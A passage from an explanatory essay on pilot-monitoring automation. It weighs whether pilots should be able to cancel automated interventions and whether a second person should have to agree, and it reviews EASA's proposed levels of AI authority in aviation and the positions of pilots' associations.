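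It would make more sense to give the first officer full authority as soon as he sits down, but to limit how much of it he needs to use. The autopilot would keep flying, and the aircraft would show him what had changed since he went to sleep. He would then accept or reject the diversion the two pilots had already discussed. Zon and Roelen want guidelines on which decisions a pilot can safely make at this stage, because pilots are bad at judging their own grogginess.

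During the first four minutes, the captain could not exercise command and the first officer did not yet know that it had passed to him. The system followed decisions that two fit pilots had made, first the cleared route and later the agreed airport. This took much less authority than choosing a destination by its own ranking would have. Relying on earlier decisions has limits, because a storm may have closed the agreed airport in the meantime, and over an ocean the nearest alternative may be hours away.

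Waiting fifteen minutes before turning is a compromise. The captain may need a hospital, so turning sooner could help, but a first officer who sleeps through one alarm may wake at the next, and he can then make a better decision than the software. The cabin crew can start first aid and shake the first officer awake long before the aircraft turns.

Passengers can't yet rely on the first step of this sequence, detection, or the last, landing. Without an automated landing, the aircraft would keep flying until someone woke up or the fuel ran out.

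### The cancel dilemma

In every row of that table, whoever presses the button gets control. This protects a fit captain from a faulty sensor, and it would protect a hostile captain equally well. Removing the button would stop a hostile pilot but also leave a fit one unable to override a faulty sensor. Checking identity or alertness would not help, because the Germanwings co-pilot was an authorised pilot in his own seat and would have passed an alertness test.

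The dilemma hardly arises, though, for a system that acts only when the pilot stops responding. A pilot who means harm can answer the prompts, so the system never takes control. Removing the cancel button would do almost nothing to stop him and would make things much harder for fit pilots. Garmin's choice to let any pilot disconnect the autoland, even an impaired one, is therefore easier to defend than it first looks.

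Whether the pilot should be able to cancel an automated intervention is a real dilemma when the trigger is something a conscious pilot does, such as descending towards high ground, or when someone else starts the system. For example, a button that let flight attendants start an emergency landing would be useless against a hostile pilot who could cancel it. If the pilot could not cancel it, anyone who reached the button could take the aircraft from a fit crew, and a false alarm in the cabin would have the same result.

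A partial solution is to let the pilot cancel anything the system does to the flight path, but not the alarm in the rest compartment. A hostile pilot could then no longer use the time before his colleague found out, and a fit pilot would only have to explain the alarm to the colleague it woke.

On a reduced-crew flight, for example, the alarm could sound whenever the aircraft left its cleared altitude with one pilot at the controls. The Germanwings descent lasted just over ten minutes, so a colleague who reached the cockpit in four would have about six left, provided he could get in, which the Germanwings captain could not. Zon and Roelen note that a security threat may also block the resting pilot's way to the cockpit, depending on where the rest area is. A bunk inside the locked area, with no further door that the pilot at the controls could bar, would make this alarm more useful than any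 improvement to its software would.

This approach leaves final authority with the person at the controls, so it can't stop them if the colleague arrives too late, and it is useless near the ground.

### Requiring a second person to agree

Another proposal is for the system to stop intervening only when two people tell it to. Neither a hostile captain nor a confused one could cancel an intervention alone, and a fit crew could cancel a mistaken one with two button presses. When two alert pilots are sitting side by side, this delays cancellation by a second or two in most emergencies.

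Requiring a second person to unlock full control is a far greater problem in the situations where monitoring is supposed to help. On a reduced-crew flight the second person is in bed, and the aircraft travels 60 kilometres in the four minutes he takes to arrive. A captain facing sudden dives like those on Qantas 72 could not wait for anyone. If one pilot has collapsed, the other has the greatest need of full control but could not get it unless the software accepted that the colleague was unfit, a judgement that today's sensors make badly.

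The rule also changes who commands. If the captain wants to cancel the intervention and the first officer refuses, it continues, so the software prevails whenever the pilots disagree. American rules give the captain full authority over the other crew members, while this rule would give each of them a veto over the captain's decision to cancel. A veto might have helped on Japan Air Lines 350, because the captain was ill and both his colleagues were right. But if a sensor is faulty and the first officer is slow to notice, the veto would keep a fit captain from saving the aircraft.

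A flight attendant could be the second person. EASA already recommends having two authorised people in the cockpit throughout the flight. Read literally, that would put an attendant beside the lone pilot for the whole rest period. But an attendant could hardly judge whether an automatic descent is a mistake, and a frightened one would probably agree with whichever pilot was speaking.

Someone on the ground would be awake, and sending a yes or no needs a much simpler link than flying the aircraft remotely. But this person would know less than the captain about smoke, noise or a failing instrument, and would share command of every flight on which the system acted. The designer would also have to decide what happens when the link fails. Letting the captain cancel alone would remove the protection against a hostile captain, but preventing him from doing so would mean that a radio fault could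 deny him control of the aircraft.

Requiring a second person's agreement is worth the delay for a few commands that are rarely urgent, such as shutting down an engine that is running normally in cruise. The crew should not need it to stop a system that may be causing the emergency.

### What EASA asks about human authority

EASA is writing rules for artificial intelligence in aviation, partly because the European Union's AI Act requires it to. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, it covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says it classifies AI systems by their level of authority and adjusts its requirements to how much they affect safety.

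EASA (2026) set out the levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September:

- **Level 0** systems gather and analyse information, with no direct contact with the user and no link to a decision.
- **Level 1** systems help a person to take in information or decide.
- **Level 2** systems take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3** systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

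The proposed third issue of the agency's *Concept Paper* on AI, published on 3 June 2026, is the first to explore the highest level. In its announcement, EASA (2026) said such systems allow operations in which the human user is remote or "not present during the operation". The paper is guidance on possible future rules, not law, and the public could comment on it until 12 August.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the 239-page document, the human can override the system at any moment at Level 2. At Level 3 the system has full authority, either with a remote person who can step in when alerted or with no person involved. The post also describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human overseer. These details are second-hand, but the account of Level 2 fits an example from the previous edition in which the flight crew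 could override and disconnect the system at any time, as reported in Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA discusses autonomous operations in new artificial intelligence paper*.

Most of what a pilot monitor might do fits somewhere on this scale. A drowsiness warning belongs at Level 1. A system that holds the aircraft on course looks like Level 2 while a fit pilot can cancel it, and becomes Level 3 when no pilot can. The same equipment can therefore change level in flight, with no change to its software, because the pilots' condition has changed. If a monitor were certified on the assumption that someone can override it, that assumption would fail when the monitor was needed most.

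A system that overrules a conscious pilot doesn't fit any level well. Because the pilot is present and objecting, the system fails the Level 2 condition as the blog post describes it, and Level 3 seems meant for cases where people are far away or absent.

Whether the framework applies also depends on the technique. According to the blog post, EASA's definition of AI covers systems that infer their outputs by learning from data or reasoning over stored knowledge, and excludes traditional programs in which people wrote every rule. A camera system that had learned to recognise a sleeping face would count as AI, but a simple timer that started an emergency landing after two minutes of silence would not, though it would take just as much authority. Ordinary certification rules would still apply to the timer, but the questions about authority are worth asking about both systems.

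In its September paper, EASA says that human oversight has to cover training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. In the worked example, that means asking whether a first officer who has just woken up can supervise a diversion, which nobody can yet answer with much confidence. EASA also suggests asking who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but leaves the answer to the authorities and the applicants.

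### What pilots and manufacturers say

In a joint position summarised by African Pilot (2026), the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) hold that accountability and authority must align. They argue that people who answer for the outcome must keep enough control over the systems they use, and enough understanding of them, and that AI should be a support tool and never an "executive agent".

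Accountability and authority should belong together, and this is a strong objection to software that overrules a fit captain. It doesn't count against software that lands an aircraft whose pilots are unconscious, because nobody would hold the pilots responsible for that landing. The broader demand that AI should never be an executive agent, read literally, would forbid an AI system to carry out such a landing, which is clearly against the passengers' interest.

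The associations also say that only trained pilots should assess a pilot's performance. They say this about training, but the same principle could apply in flight. It would allow a monitor to call a colleague to look at the pilot, but not to declare the pilot unfit.

Pilots are firmer about reduced crews. In FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*, Juan-Carlos Lozano of the ECA says the push for them is "commercially driven" and that new technology must complement the multi-pilot crew, not replace it. His position still allows any monitoring that helps two pilots at the controls, including alarms about a drowsy colleague.

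Manufacturers have published much less about authority. In the European study, they said that existing automation, with new procedures and training, could support one pilot in cruise, and that the autopilot would have to be engaged and working before the other pilot left. They gave no details of how the aircraft would monitor the remaining pilot, so they did not explain what it would do if it flagged the pilot as unfit and the pilot pressed the button to say he was fine.

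FLYER also quotes the study on a future "Smart Cockpit", which might make new kinds of operation possible if it monitored the crew's alertness, reduced their workload and included "a solution to prevent security threats". The technology would first have to prove beneficial on normal two-pilot flights. That order makes sense because two fit pilots can safely cancel false alarms and count them.

The security condition is much harder to meet. A pilot alone for two hours has far more opportunity for deliberate harm than one whose colleague has gone to the toilet, and a monitor triggered by silence will not detect such harm. A flight attendant in the spare seat, or an alarm that the pilot flying alone can't cancel, might bring the other pilot back in time. If neither is enough, the remaining technical solution is an aircraft that overrules a conscious pilot, the option the pilots' associations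 are least willing to accept.
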